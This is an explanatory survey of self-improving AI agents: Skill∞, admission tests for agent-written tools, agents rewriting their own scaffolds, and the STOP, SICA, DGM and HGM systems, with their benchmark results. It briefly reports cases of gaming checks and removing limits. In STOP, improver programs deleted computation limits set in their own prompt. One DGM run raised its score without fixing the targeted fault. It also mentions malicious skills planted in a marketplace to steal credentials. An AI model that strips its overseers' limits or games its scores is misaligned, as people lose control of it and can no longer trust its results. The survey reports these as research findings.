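SkillEvolver's procedure for improving skills stays the same however often an agent uses it. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that can also improve that procedure. The system starts from a nearly empty skill that identifies the task and gives only general advice. An optimising agent then repeats the following steps, illustrated here with a task in which an agent has to export the parts of a 3D scene, first as individual files and then combined into larger sections.

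1. **Diagnosis.** Other agents attempt a practice task with the current skill, and the optimising agent reads the records. In the example, all 60 individual parts passed, but a combined section was far from the correct shape. Its measured error was 103, and the limit was 0.0002.
2. **Candidates.** The optimising agent makes one or two edited copies of the skill. For each, it writes down what it observed, what it changed, what effect it expects and what result would prove it wrong. Here it added an export script, with rules for which section each part belongs to and how to place it in the scene.
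3. **Evaluation.** Agents attempt a set of validation tasks with each candidate. The software records the score and whether the agents loaded the skill.
4. **Independent review.** A separate session receives the old and new versions, the written proposal and the results, but not the optimising agent's reasoning. It rejects candidates that change nothing of substance, that no agent loaded or that are unusable.
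5. **Selection.** The optimising agent chooses a version to continue from, or stops. It doesn't have to take the one with the highest score. It may keep a candidate that only ties with the old version if the records show progress on the fault it was meant to fix.

Each skill gets at most four candidates. The starting skill for the 3D export task failed all five test runs, and the finished one passed all five.

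### The optimising procedure as a skill file

The instructions for this loop are themselves in a SKILL.md file, together with reference documents and a script. The optimising agent can therefore run the same loop on its own instructions. It needs a way to score them, and Tao and colleagues use the improvement in the skills that the instructions produce. For a procedure m and a practice problem q, the gain is

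gain(m, q) = score of the finished skill − score of the starting skill

and the score of m is the average gain over all the practice problems. Suppose that one version of the procedure raises one skill from 0.2 to 0.8 and another from 0.4 to 0.6. The gains are 0.6 and 0.2, so the procedure scores 0.4. A new version that scores 0.5 on the same two problems has produced better skills on average. The calculation itself is outside the file, so the agent can't raise the score by editing the formula.

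In the actual run, the optimising agent noticed that its instructions had led it to accept two candidates in a row for the 3D task that did not fix the fault. The second had only tied with the previous version. The agent wrote a stricter rule that required it to check the records for progress on the intended fault before choosing a tied candidate. This raised the procedure's score from 0.55 to 0.83. The agent applied the new rule in the next round, when another change to the procedure produced a tie.

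The rule also changed what the agent did later. Across the 83 tasks, the original procedure selected 83% of tied candidates, compared with 54% for the revised one.

This is recursive self-improvement on a very small scale. The agent tried four new versions of the procedure and kept two changes, while the model's weights stayed the same.

### Results with GPT-6 Luna

Tao and colleagues tested each approach five times on each of the 83 tasks, with GPT-6 Luna in Codex CLI:

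| Skills | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Self-written, before attempting the task | 42.9% |
| Written with skill-creator | 48.0% |
| SkillEvolver | 54.5% |
| Skill∞, with the original procedure | 55.9% |
| Curated | 56.4% |
| Skill∞, with the revised procedure | 60.7% |

SkillEvolver beat curated skills by 13 points with Claude Opus 4.6, but here it scored slightly below them. One result with one model is therefore weak evidence that agents write better skills than people. The evidence for Skill∞ is stronger, because it also beat curated skills with another model, GPT-5.6 Luna (66.5% to 61.2%), and with another scaffold, OpenCode (56.9% to 53.3%).

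The benefit of revising the procedure is less certain. The difference between 55.9% and 60.7% is 20 of the 415 test runs. The number of passing runs rose by 24 in software engineering, media and mathematics combined, and fell by 4 across the other five fields. All five runs on a task use the same skill, so the whole difference could come from four tasks that went from never passing to always passing. Tao and colleagues tested only one revised procedure in this comparison, and another revision might have done better or worse.

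### How fair is the comparison with human authors?

The optimising agent had information that the benchmark's human contributors were not supposed to use. Li and colleagues required contributors to draw on public sources or earlier experience, independently of the benchmark. The agent's instructions allow it to read the practice task's tests and reference solution. In the 3D example, it read the program that generates the correct answers and found the rule for assigning parts to sections. It also saw how agents failed with each draft of the skill and could revise it several times.

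The human authors may also have had advantages, however. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* that the curated skills fit their tasks too closely. One task asks for the days on which certain rivers flooded, and its three skills together come close to a complete solution. They explain how to download the water levels, give the exact web address of the flood thresholds and include code for counting the days.

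The practice tasks also resemble the test tasks. Tao and colleagues used a set that Zhang and colleagues had generated by changing the files and data in each SkillsBench task, and sometimes its subject, while keeping the same kind of test and form of output. An agent that learns what the practice tests check therefore knows much of what the final tests will check. This knowledge is valuable because Li and colleagues found that the most effective curated skills include exact formats and other details that the tests check.

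Practice can also mislead an agent when the practice task differs from the test. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, the agent practiced on a medical form and was tested on a California court form. It learned to leave a box empty if the case description didn't mention it. Some boxes on the court form needed an explicit "no", so all five runs with the skill failed, while all four without it passed.

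Tao and colleagues don't say where they got the validation tasks they used to choose between candidates. If these overlapped with the final test tasks, that would bias the result in favour of Skill∞. None of these studies gave human authors the same practice tasks, test results and chances to revise that the agent had, so they can't show whether the agent writes better skills or simply had better feedback.

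Optimising one skill took an average of 8.7 million input tokens and 66,000 output tokens. About 94% of the input was text that the model had already processed, which is cheaper to reuse. Revising the procedure took as much computation as optimising about eleven skills, which adds less than 15% to the total for all 83. The studies don't report how many working hours the curated skills took to produce.

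Generating more candidates may improve the results further. Tao and colleagues raised the pass rate from 47.5% with one candidate to 82.5% with eight, but they chose tasks on which their method had already worked well, so the gain would probably be smaller on other tasks.

Curated skills were still better in three of the eight fields:

| Field | Tasks | No skills | Curated skills | Skill∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
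| Software engineering | 14 | 40.0% | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 51.4% | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| Natural science | 14 | 50.0% | 67.1% | 57.1% |
| Finance and economics | 9 | 28.9% | 37.8% | 26.7% |
| Office work | 14 | 68.6% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Media | 9 | 55.6% | 68.9% | 84.4% |
| Industrial systems | 11 | 23.6% | 41.8% | 47.3% |
| Mathematics | 5 | 36.0% | 40.0% | 92.0% |

Overall, Skill∞ passed 18 more runs than curated skills did, and 13 of those came from the five mathematics tasks. On the other 78 tasks, its lead is 1.3 points. This is not a fair estimate of its lead, because any method looks worse when its best field is left out, but it shows how much the lead depends on a few tasks.

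With the other model and the other scaffold, results in cybersecurity and finance varied, but Skill∞ again did better in software engineering and mathematics, and curated skills again did better in natural science. This may be because an agent can work out a programming or mathematical method by trial and error, whereas some scientific conventions are hard to guess. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that curated skills tended to do better on tasks with very specialised notation or conventions.

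The two kinds of skill also solved different tasks. On tasks that agents never solved without skills but passed at least 40% of the time with curated ones, Skill∞ reached 29.2%. It reached 30.5% on the 19 tasks that agents never solved, either with curated skills or with no skills. An optimising agent starting from a curated skill might do better than either, but Tao and colleagues didn't test this.

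### Finding a skill among 34,000

In these tests, the right skill was already installed, but a user of a public collection first has to find it. In an April 2026 study, Liu, Ji and colleagues collected 34,198 skills from public software projects. At 100 tokens per skill, the names and descriptions alone would take up about 3.4 million tokens, more than three times the largest Claude context window. The agent therefore has to search the collection instead of reading the whole list.

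To test the search, the researchers added SkillsBench's curated skills to the collection and measured what share of them appeared in the top five results. A single search that ranked skills by how similar their names and descriptions were to the task description found 47.0%. When Claude Opus 4.6 could try several queries and inspect the results, it found 65.5%. With keyword search alone, it found 26.6%.

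They then made the conditions gradually more realistic, on 84 tasks with three runs each:

| Available skills | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Curated, with the agent free to choose | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Five search results, curated skills in the collection | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Five search results, no curated skills in the collection | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
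| None | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

Claude gradually lost most of the benefit. When the collection contained no curated skills, Claude scored 3 points higher than with no skills at all, a difference of about eight of 252 runs, which could easily be chance. Kimi and Qwen did slightly worse in that setting than with no skills.

Agents also often fail to load all the relevant skills they already have installed. When Claude had the curated skills installed and could choose which to load, it loaded all of them in 49% of runs. After the researchers added irrelevant skills to bring the total to five, that fell to 31%, and the pass rate fell from 51.2% to 43.5%. Li and colleagues had concluded that discovering skills is usually not the main obstacle, but their agents had only a few relevant skills to choose from. Scaffolds also differ in how readily an agent loads a skill. Kimi, which ran in a different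 scaffold from Claude, loaded at least one curated skill in 86% of runs, compared with 62% for Claude, but solved fewer tasks.

Liu and colleagues also had the agent rewrite the skills it found. The agent attempted the task, judged its own result without seeing the tests, and combined the useful parts of several skills into new ones. Claude's pass rate rose from 40.1% to 48.2% on a fresh attempt with the new skills when the collection included the curated skills. Without the curated skills, the rate fell from 38.4% to 37.9%, so rewriting seems to help only if the agent has found something relevant.

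On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks with no curated skills, Claude solved 57.7% without skills, 61.4% with skills from the collection and 65.5% after rewriting those skills. But the rewriting agent had already attempted each task once, and the agent without skills had not. Some of the last gain may come from the extra attempt, as some of TroVE's gain did when its 15 programs were compared with a single one.

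## How a new extension is checked before it is kept

Agents differ in how they decide whether to keep a tool or skill file they have written. Voyager uses a second copy of its model to decide, ASI repeats the task, and Hermes Agent normally saves its changes without approval. The admission test, the check made before an extension is kept, matters more than a check on a single answer because a fault in a stored extension affects every later task that uses it.

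### How one fault spreads

Let q be the probability that a new tool is faulty, m the probability that the admission test misses the fault, and n the number of later tasks that use the tool. If a faulty tool spoils every task, the expected number of spoiled tasks per new tool is

q · m · n

Suppose that one new tool in ten is faulty, that the agent uses each tool in 50 tasks, and that a faulty tool spoils every task it is used in. Without a test, each new tool spoils an average of 0.1 × 50 = 5 tasks. A test that catches 80% of faults reduces this average to 1, preventing four failures per new tool. The same test applied to a single answer with the same error rate would prevent an average of only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 failures.

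If each script had a 10% chance of a fault, writing a new one for each of the 50 tasks would also spoil five of them on average, but those failures would be scattered and have different causes. A faulty stored tool makes the same mistake 50 times, so comparing this week's result with last week's won't reveal it. The fault can also affect other kinds of work, because agents often retrieve procedures they wrote for a different task.

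### Running the code

The simplest test is to run the code and see whether it crashes. This catches syntax errors and missing packages, but not code that runs and gives a wrong answer. Chuang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Improving Agent that Grows its Own DSL*, measured how much it misses. They took 14 correct functions that an agent had written for analysing sales data and made 138 faulty variants, each with one small change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus sign. Of these, 129 passed a test that only required the code to run.

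### Tests written by the same model

A unit test runs a function on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. LATM took its expected results from problems with known answers. Without such answers, the model has to supply the expected results itself, and it may repeat the mistake it made in the code.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this with five models. They collected faulty programs that the models had written, then asked the same models for unit tests. A test counted as detecting the fault only if the faulty program failed it and a correct program passed. When the model wrote its tests in the same conversation as the faulty code, the tests detected about 14% of the faults. When it had only the task description, they detected about 25%. The researchers had selected faults that were hard to find, so both figures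 would probably be higher for ordinary mistakes.

When Claude Haiku 4.5 saw the code and had to question its own tests, it wrote almost twice as many tests as it did from the task description alone, but they detected fewer faults. The likely reason, described in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), is that the model mistakes the faulty behavior for the intended behavior and writes tests that confirm it. Finding an input that triggers a fault is only part of the difficulty. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), models received such inputs and a description of the correct behavior, but their tests still detected at most about 30% of the faults.

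Model-written tests can do much better in other circumstances. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) reports that they detected 69% of 29 real bugs in Python projects, while the human-written tests detected 17.2%. The model had relevant context for each bug, whereas the human tests were general-purpose, so the comparison doesn't show that models write better tests under equal conditions. An agent that has just written a new tool lacks that context because it doesn't know where the tool's bugs are.

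### Agreement among samples and judge models

The model can also produce several solutions and keep what most of them agree on, as TroVE did. This removes mistakes that vary between attempts, but not those the model makes every time. Of Chuang and colleagues' 138 faulty variants, a rule based on self-consistency admitted 129, no fewer than the rule that the code must run. A rule that favored a more compact library, much as DreamCoder does, admitted 101.

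A judge model reads the extension and evaluates it, as the reviewer in Skill∞ does. It can detect a problem that no test input would trigger. Chuang and colleagues asked a judge for five verdicts on each function and took the majority. The judge rejected all 138 faulty variants, but also 2 of the 14 correct functions. Both did useful work but didn't quite match their descriptions. One was described as returning results in order of first appearance, but it sorted them.

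The judge did well on these short functions with clear descriptions, but it could miss more in long skill files. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of changing skill libraries, warns that a judge's standards can drift and that an extension can meet the judge's criteria without being any good.

### Results on held-out tasks

An extension can also work as described and still not help. To test whether it helps, the agent can attempt tasks that the extension's author hasn't seen, once with the extension and once without it, and compare the scores. This comparison misses any harm that the score doesn't measure, and an agent that can influence the score may learn to game it.

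Luck is also easy to mistake for improvement. Chettupalli and Dingari (2026, *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*) simulated a registry, a public collection that admits skills based on their results, with a permitted error rate of 5%. When the registry repeated a standard significance test after every task and stopped at the first good result, it admitted useless skills 20.0 to 34.5% of the time. Even with a test that was valid for a single attempt, it admitted a useless skill 42.4% of the time if the skill's author could submit it 20 times. A 2.7% chance of admission per attempt would produce about this rate, since 1 − 0.973²⁰ ≈ 0.42. An agent that keeps rewriting a skill until it passes also gets many chances to pass by luck.

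Their solution to the first problem treats the test as a series of bets. In a simple version, the registry starts with a stake of 1. The stake grows by 25% whenever the agent passes a task only with the skill, shrinks by 25% whenever it passes only without the skill, and otherwise stays the same. The registry admits the skill if the stake reaches 20. With a useless skill, gains and losses are equally likely, so the stake doesn't grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often the registry checks the results. A skill that made the difference on every task would be admitted after 14 tasks, because 1.25¹⁴ ≈ 22.7.

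To deal with resubmission, the registry divides the 5% error rate among all possible attempts. The first attempt gets 2.2%, the second 0.7% and the tenth about 0.05%, and the total never exceeds 5%. A lower error rate requires a higher stake, about 46 for the first attempt. With this rule, the registry accepted the useless skill only 2.4% of the time over 20 attempts.

Such a test needs many tasks. Chettupalli and Dingari estimate that testing a typical helpful skill from SkillsBench would take 56 hidden tasks, or 135 if the registry also limits the share of useless skills in the whole library. SkillsBench provides 18 comparisons for each skill, enough to admit an average of only 2.4 of 87 skills under the stricter rule. The cost is modest where software can generate new tasks and check the answers. In live tests with Claude Haiku 5.5, the method admitted two helpful skills after 28 and 52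 tasks and rejected one that contained leaked answers. Each of these studies cost less than $10.

The runs with and without the skill also have to happen at the same time. When the registry reused outdated scores for the agent without the skill, every decision rule admitted useless skills at least 65% of the time.

### Human review

People can consider questions that automatic tests don't cover, such as whether an agent should have a certain tool at all. But they are slow and make mistakes too, as the people who checked TroVE's answers did. A growing library can also produce more changes than anyone has time to read.

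*Learning by Doing* (2026) describes Zep, a system that turns records of an agent's work into skills. Zep can accept skills automatically once they pass its checks, but the owner can require human approval for any skill that uses particular tools. The reviewer sees related changes together and must approve all or none of them, so an approval can't leave out a change that conflicts with the others.

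### Two implementations and a conservation law

Chuang and colleagues, most of whose paper is about a different kind of admission test, wanted an agent to extend itself without known answers, rewards or a judge. Their agent answers questions about a merchant's transactions by writing short expressions in a small query language. In one experiment, the language starts with nine operators, such as sum and mean, none of which can add up the amounts for each buyer separately. The agent uses an openly available Qwen model, whose weights stay fixed, and adds operators in four steps:

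1. The model proposes questions and writes an expression for each. If it needs an operator that doesn't exist, it makes up a name for one. The software counts which missing abilities come up most often.
2. The model writes one of the missing operators as a Python function, followed by a second implementation in a different style. It also states conservation laws that the results should obey.
3. The software runs both implementations on the records of 63 invented merchants and on unusual inputs, such as an empty table. It admits the operator only if the two agree and the laws hold.
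4. The agent looks for new questions that it can now answer. It keeps a question only if a second expression, written from the question's wording alone, gives the same result for every merchant.

A small table of transactions shows what a conservation law is:

| Buyer | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ana | $20 |
| Ben | $15 |
| Ana | $10 |
| Cem | $5 |
| Ben | $30 |

The new operator, `per_group_sum`, should return 30 for Ana, 45 for Ben and 5 for Cem. Each row belongs to exactly one buyer, so the buyers' totals must add up to the total of the whole column:

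30 + 45 + 5 = 20 + 15 + 10 + 5 + 30 = 80

The software can check this with the existing sum operator, without knowing the right total for any buyer. If a faulty implementation returned each buyer's largest payment instead, the results would be 20, 30 and 5. These add up to 55, so the implementation would fail the check.

The law doesn't catch every error. An implementation that swapped Ana's and Ben's totals would still reach 80. When Chuang and colleagues tried swaps of this kind, the operators passed both checks, which compared only summaries such as the sum or the largest total. The mistake was harmless at the time because no query could retrieve one particular buyer's total. If someone later added such a lookup, the stored operator could give wrong answers. Repeating the test with a lookup caught all four swaps, as long as the second implementation was independent.

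On the 138 faulty variants and 14 correct functions, the checks gave these results:

| Admission test | Faulty variants admitted | Correct functions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The code runs | 129 | 0 |
| Two implementations agree | 0 | 0 |
| Two implementations agree, but both have the same fault | 129 | 0 |
| The conservation laws hold | 10 | 1 |
| Both checks | 0 | 1 |
| Both checks, with the same fault in both implementations | 10 | 1 |
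| A judge model approves | 0 | 2 |

The full test rejected all 138 faulty variants, but the setup made this almost certain. The researchers put the fault in only one of the two implementations, so the test could compare it with a correct one, and they had already discarded any variant that gave the same results as the original on their test inputs. The results with the same fault in both implementations are more informative. The comparison then caught none of the variants, but the conservation laws still caught all but 10.

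In real use, the test's reliability depends on how independent the two implementations are. The result stayed at 138 out of 138 when a model from another company, Google's Gemma, wrote the second implementation. The researchers also checked the query language against separately written software on 3,000 other merchants. The two agreed on every type of exact calculation, apart from differences in how they handled ties.

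After two rounds of adding operators, the agent could answer 336 types of question, up from 10, and 116 of these used an operator it had added. The number of types grew from 15 to 162 with business accounts and from 13 to 248 with patient records.

In six runs, the test admitted only 41 of 384 drafts. It rejected most of the others because they used programming features that the system forbids for safety. It also rejected some correct drafts because the model had stated a false law. In one case, the model wrote a correct function for each buyer's average payment but claimed that the averages should add up to the total. In the table above, the averages add up to 42.50, while the total is 80.

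Some useful operators have no suitable law. The agent often needed an operator to find the most frequent value, such as the country with the most purchases, but no total depends on which country that is. It could only find out how many purchases came from that country, because the counts for all countries must add up to the number of rows. Outside exact calculations, comparing two implementations also fails, because two good summaries of a report will differ in wording, and there is no total to check them against.

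### Checking again after admission

A tool that passes its test can stop working later, for instance when a supplier changes the layout of its sales reports. *Towards Agentic Robots* points out that if a library checks skills only when they are added, a flawed skill stays until something revises it.

*Dynamic Agent Skills* describes libraries that admit extensions in stages. A new skill may start on trial, and the system can promote, suspend or remove it as evidence comes in. One system, PSN, reverses a change if the success rate on three recent tasks falls by more than 20%. One additional failure is enough to trigger a reversal, so the rule reacts quickly but will also reverse some good changes by chance. *Skill-V* (2026) instead gives each skill a contract that states what the agent should observe if the skill works. The agent tests the contract against new experience and revises the skill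 when the two conflict.

Revising a skill doesn't always repair it. In *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills*, the agent that learned to use GIMP kept editing a procedure for adding transparency to an image, but the task succeeded in only 2 of 35 rounds.

### Unsafe tools, self-made and imported

Unlike a fixed set of tools, a growing library needs ongoing security review, because each new tool may contain a weakness and a new task may use an old tool in a way nobody considered.

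Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested both risks with eight models in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. In each of 25 cases, an agent first received a harmless task for which it could make a tool, then a similar task in which careless use of that tool could do damage. On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks, ranging from 56% to 76% across models. In 34.5% of all cases, the tool had a weakness. In another 31%, the tool was sound, but the agent used it without a necessary precaution. An admission test that examines only the tool would miss this second group, which makes up almost half of the unsafe cases.

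In another example, an agent made a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data and later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

The researchers designed the cases to expose weaknesses and used another language model as the judge, so the rates don't show how often such problems occur in ordinary work. They also don't show how much of the danger comes from reuse, since an agent that wrote a new tool for the second task might have made the same mistakes.

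Agents did even worse with tools from outside. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, creating 371 samples, and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The six models they tested refused between 0.27% and 7.28% of the time. When two of the models were explicitly told to assess safety first, their refusal rate rose to about 69%. These models are now more than a year old, but real attacks have occurred. *SoK* describes a campaign that placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in a large marketplace for agents, where they stole passwords and access keys.

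Shao and colleagues suggest scanning each tool for weaknesses before storing it, then having a judge model check it again whenever the agent uses it in a new setting. The second check is meant to catch sound tools being used in unsafe situations. The researchers didn't test either step.

### Safeguards that an agent builds

The same process can produce tools that make an agent safer. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, describe EVOLVE, a system that examines an agent's planned actions and writes programs to detect dangerous ones. In one test, an agent was about to send money to an address it found in a notepad file. EVOLVE blocked the transfer and wrote a tool that checks whether an account is legitimate and whether the recipient's address is known.

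EVOLVE first looks for a similar tool in its library and merges the new one with it. It then runs the result in an isolated environment, and a separate auditor, also a language model, checks it for ten common types of security weakness. If the auditor finds one, it tries to repair the tool. After three failed rounds, EVOLVE discards the tool.

The audit was necessary because, with two of the models, more than 20% of the new safety tools had weaknesses of their own, and in one set of tasks the share reached 50%. The audit reduced the share from 44.78% to 8.20% on programming tasks with DeepSeek, and from 15.89% to 1.87% on financial tasks with GPT-4o. However, a language model also counted the weaknesses, so any that both it and the auditor failed to recognise would not appear in these figures.

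GPT-4o correctly classified 62.7% of 252 cases of agent behavior as safe or unsafe on its own, and 78.2% with EVOLVE's stored tools. The tools mainly reduced false alarms, since GPT-4o already caught 98% of the unsafe cases. The comparison favors the tools because EVOLVE had built them during an earlier run on the same 252 cases, and because the version with tools made more than three times as many model calls. Building on earlier tools added little in another experiment, where EVOLVE scored 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it merged new tools with stored ones and 0.89 when it used each new tool as written.

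## Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

When an agent gains a new tool or skill file, the human-written program that runs its tools and assembles its prompts usually stays the same. That program is code, so an agent that can repair other software can try to change it too. In the notation of Ren and colleagues, such an agent can edit any part of the scaffold Σ, including the control logic g, while the weights θ stay the same.

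### STOP: an improver applied to its own code

An improver is a program that takes another program and tries to return a better version. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) applies an improver to its own code, which is possible because the improver is itself a program.

Their first improver was simple. It asked GPT-4 for several better versions of a program, scored each one and returned the best. If s is the original program, u the function that scores it and L the language model, the improver I returns

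s′ = I(u, s, L)

An improver is good if the programs it returns are good, so STOP scores it by its average result on n tasks:

û(I) = (1/n) Σ u(I(u, s, L))

In each round, the current improver receives its own code as the program to improve, and û as the scoring function:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Skill∞ later scored its optimising procedure in a similar way, by how much the resulting skills improved.

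In the main test, the programs had to learn a hidden rule from examples, some of which were mislabelled. Each example was a string of ten binary digits, labelled according to whether certain secret positions contained an odd number of 1s. If the secret positions were the first and fourth, a string starting with 1000 would be odd and one starting with 1001 would be even. The programs then had to predict the right labels for new strings. With GPT-4, the improvers produced better programs, on average over five runs, after one to three rounds of rewriting themselves. With GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, two weaker models, the results got worse.

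GPT-4 turned the simple improver into more elaborate search programs. One version kept the three best solutions so far and switched between trying new ideas and refining old ones. Zelikman and colleagues took an improver from a successful run and tested it on five tasks not used in its development. It did better than the original on all five, but the gains varied widely. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT logic puzzles, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem of assigning facilities to locations.

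Zelikman and colleagues did not call this full recursive self-improvement, because the improver only found better ways of calling GPT-4 and never changed the model itself. A better improver also isn't necessarily better at improving itself, so performance could drop during a single run.

In an early version, the researchers put the limits on computation in the improver's prompt. The improver could rewrite that prompt, and later versions of the improver deleted the limits. The researchers then moved the limits into the description of the scoring function, which the improver received but couldn't edit.

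### A separate designer, or an agent that edits itself

ADAS, which *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024) introduced, divides the work between two programs. A meta agent designs new agents, and the agents it designs do the tasks. The meta agent repeats three steps:

1. It reads an archive of earlier designs and their scores, describes a new idea and writes it as code. It then reviews the design twice to check that it is new.
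2. The software tests the new agent on a set of validation tasks. If the code fails, the meta agent can revise it up to five times.
3. The new agent and its score go into the archive.

*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) lists other systems with the same loop, including AutoFlow and Weak-for-Strong. In ADAS, the meta agent writes only one function for each new agent and never edits itself, so it doesn't become more capable however good the new agents become.

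Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison removed this division in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025). Their coding agent, SICA, also edits its own code. After each round of tests, the best version so far looks through the archive, chooses an improvement and makes it. If it builds a better editing tool, it can use that tool for the next change.

SICA picks the best version by a formula that includes cost and time:

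U = 0.5 · score + 0.25 · (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 · (1 − time / 300 seconds)

Costs above $10 count as $10, and a run that reaches the time limit loses half its value. An agent that solves a problem for $2 in 120 seconds gets 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.85. If it fails after spending the same money and time, it gets 0.35. Oddly, an agent that gives up at once, at no cost, gets 0.5, the same as one that solves the problem for $10 just before the time limit.

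With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, SICA's score on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53% over 14 rounds. The score varied widely between rounds and was only 27% in the 13th. With 50 problems, chance can shift a score near 50% by about 14 points in either direction. The 36-point rise is too large to be luck, but 53% was the highest of 16 scores, so it probably overstates the improvement.

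SICA began with a tool that could only overwrite whole files and soon built one that changes selected lines. In the ninth round, it wrote a program that finds where a project defines a given name. The 15-round run cost about $7,000.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

SICA always builds on its best version, so a change that lowers the score at first gets no chance to pay off later. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept weaker versions as possible starting points. Their system, DGM, takes its name from the theoretical design in *Goedel Machines*, but relies on test results instead of proofs. Each round has five steps:

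1. The software chooses a parent from the archive, which at first contains a single agent.
2. A procedure written by people analyses the parent's benchmark records and proposes one new feature, such as a more precise editing tool.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code. The edited copy is its child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, the most successful children attempt another 140.
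5. If the child's code runs and it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even with a lower score than its parent. Otherwise, the software discards it.

Every agent in the archive has some chance of becoming a parent. Its chance rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. A simplified version of the rule is

weight = score / (1 + number of children)

An agent that solves 40% of tasks and has seven children gets a weight of 0.40 / (1 + 7) = 0.05. One that solves 20% and has one child gets 0.20 / (1 + 1) = 0.10, so it is twice as likely to be the next parent. This weighting matters because the line that led to the best agent on SWE-bench included two agents, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents but whose descendants outscored every earlier agent.

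Over 80 rounds, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in several languages. The Polyglot agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, so part of its apparent gain did not carry over to the full set. The SWE-bench score may be inflated in the same way, since it comes from tasks that the search also used to rank agents.

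The first agent had only a command line and an editor that displayed or replaced whole files. DGM changed the editor so that it could show selected lines and replace a particular piece of text. SWE-agent's designers had built similar features by hand. DGM also produced later versions that make several attempts at a task, take earlier attempts into account and have another model choose the best result. These extra steps use more computation per task, so the rise in score doesn't come from better tools alone.

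Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive, so the newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit, as in ADAS | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent, as in SICA | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |

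When the starting agent made every edit, the score still rose by 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system. More than half of the gain on each benchmark therefore didn't depend on the editing agent getting better. Three repeated runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its result there is fairly stable. The reduced versions have only one reported score each, so the exact gaps are less certain.

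There is also more direct evidence that the agents became better editors. In the full system, 51.3% of children on SWE-bench (about 41 of 80) could still edit code, compared with 32.5% (about 26 of 80) when the starting agent made every edit.

A DGM run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, roughly three times as much as a SICA run. Live-SWE-agent, which needs no search beforehand, later scored higher than DGM on a shared set of 60 problems. In a separate DGM experiment on correcting a fault in the agents, one run raised its score without fixing the fault.

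### Judging an agent by its descendants

SICA and DGM are both based on the assumption that agents that program better are also better starting points for further changes. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. The correlations were weak, at 0.44 for SICA and 0.29 for DGM on SWE-bench, and 0.27 and 0.38 on Polyglot.

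Their system, HGM, therefore judges an agent by its whole line of descent. The quantity it tries to estimate is the score that the best agent in that line will have reached by the end of the search. Its estimate is

(tasks solved by the agent and all its descendants) / (tasks they attempted)

Suppose agent A solved 12 of 20 tasks, and its two children solved 6 and 5. Agent B solved 9 of 20, and its two children solved 12 and 13. A's line has solved 23 of 60 tasks, or 38%, and B's has solved 34 of 60, or 57%. With the same number of children each, DGM would favour A as the next parent, but HGM would favour B.

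HGM chooses each parent partly by chance, because a line with few results may be better than its success rate suggests. It draws a random number for each agent from a range centred near the success rate of that agent's line, and the agent with the highest number becomes the parent. The range is wide when a line has few results, so little-tested lines still get chances. As the search nears its end, the ranges narrow and HGM concentrates on the lines that have done best.

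Testing is also more flexible. DGM gives each new agent a block of tasks, whereas HGM assigns one task at a time and can stop testing an agent that keeps failing. It creates a new agent whenever

N^0.6 ≥ number of agents

where N is the number of tests so far. After 100 tests there can be about 16 agents, and after 800 about 55. The rest of the budget goes into finding out which agents are good.

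Wang and colleagues compared the three systems with the same starting agent and a limit of 800 tests:

| System | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | Polyglot | Processor-hours on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% | Unfinished because of repeated errors |
| DGM | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1,231 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 30.5% | 517 |

HGM beat DGM by about two tasks on each benchmark, so chance could explain the lead. The time saving is clearer, but some of it comes from running edits and tests in parallel, which DGM could also do more of. The better evidence for the new way of choosing parents is that its estimate correlated with the later success of an agent's descendants, at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot.

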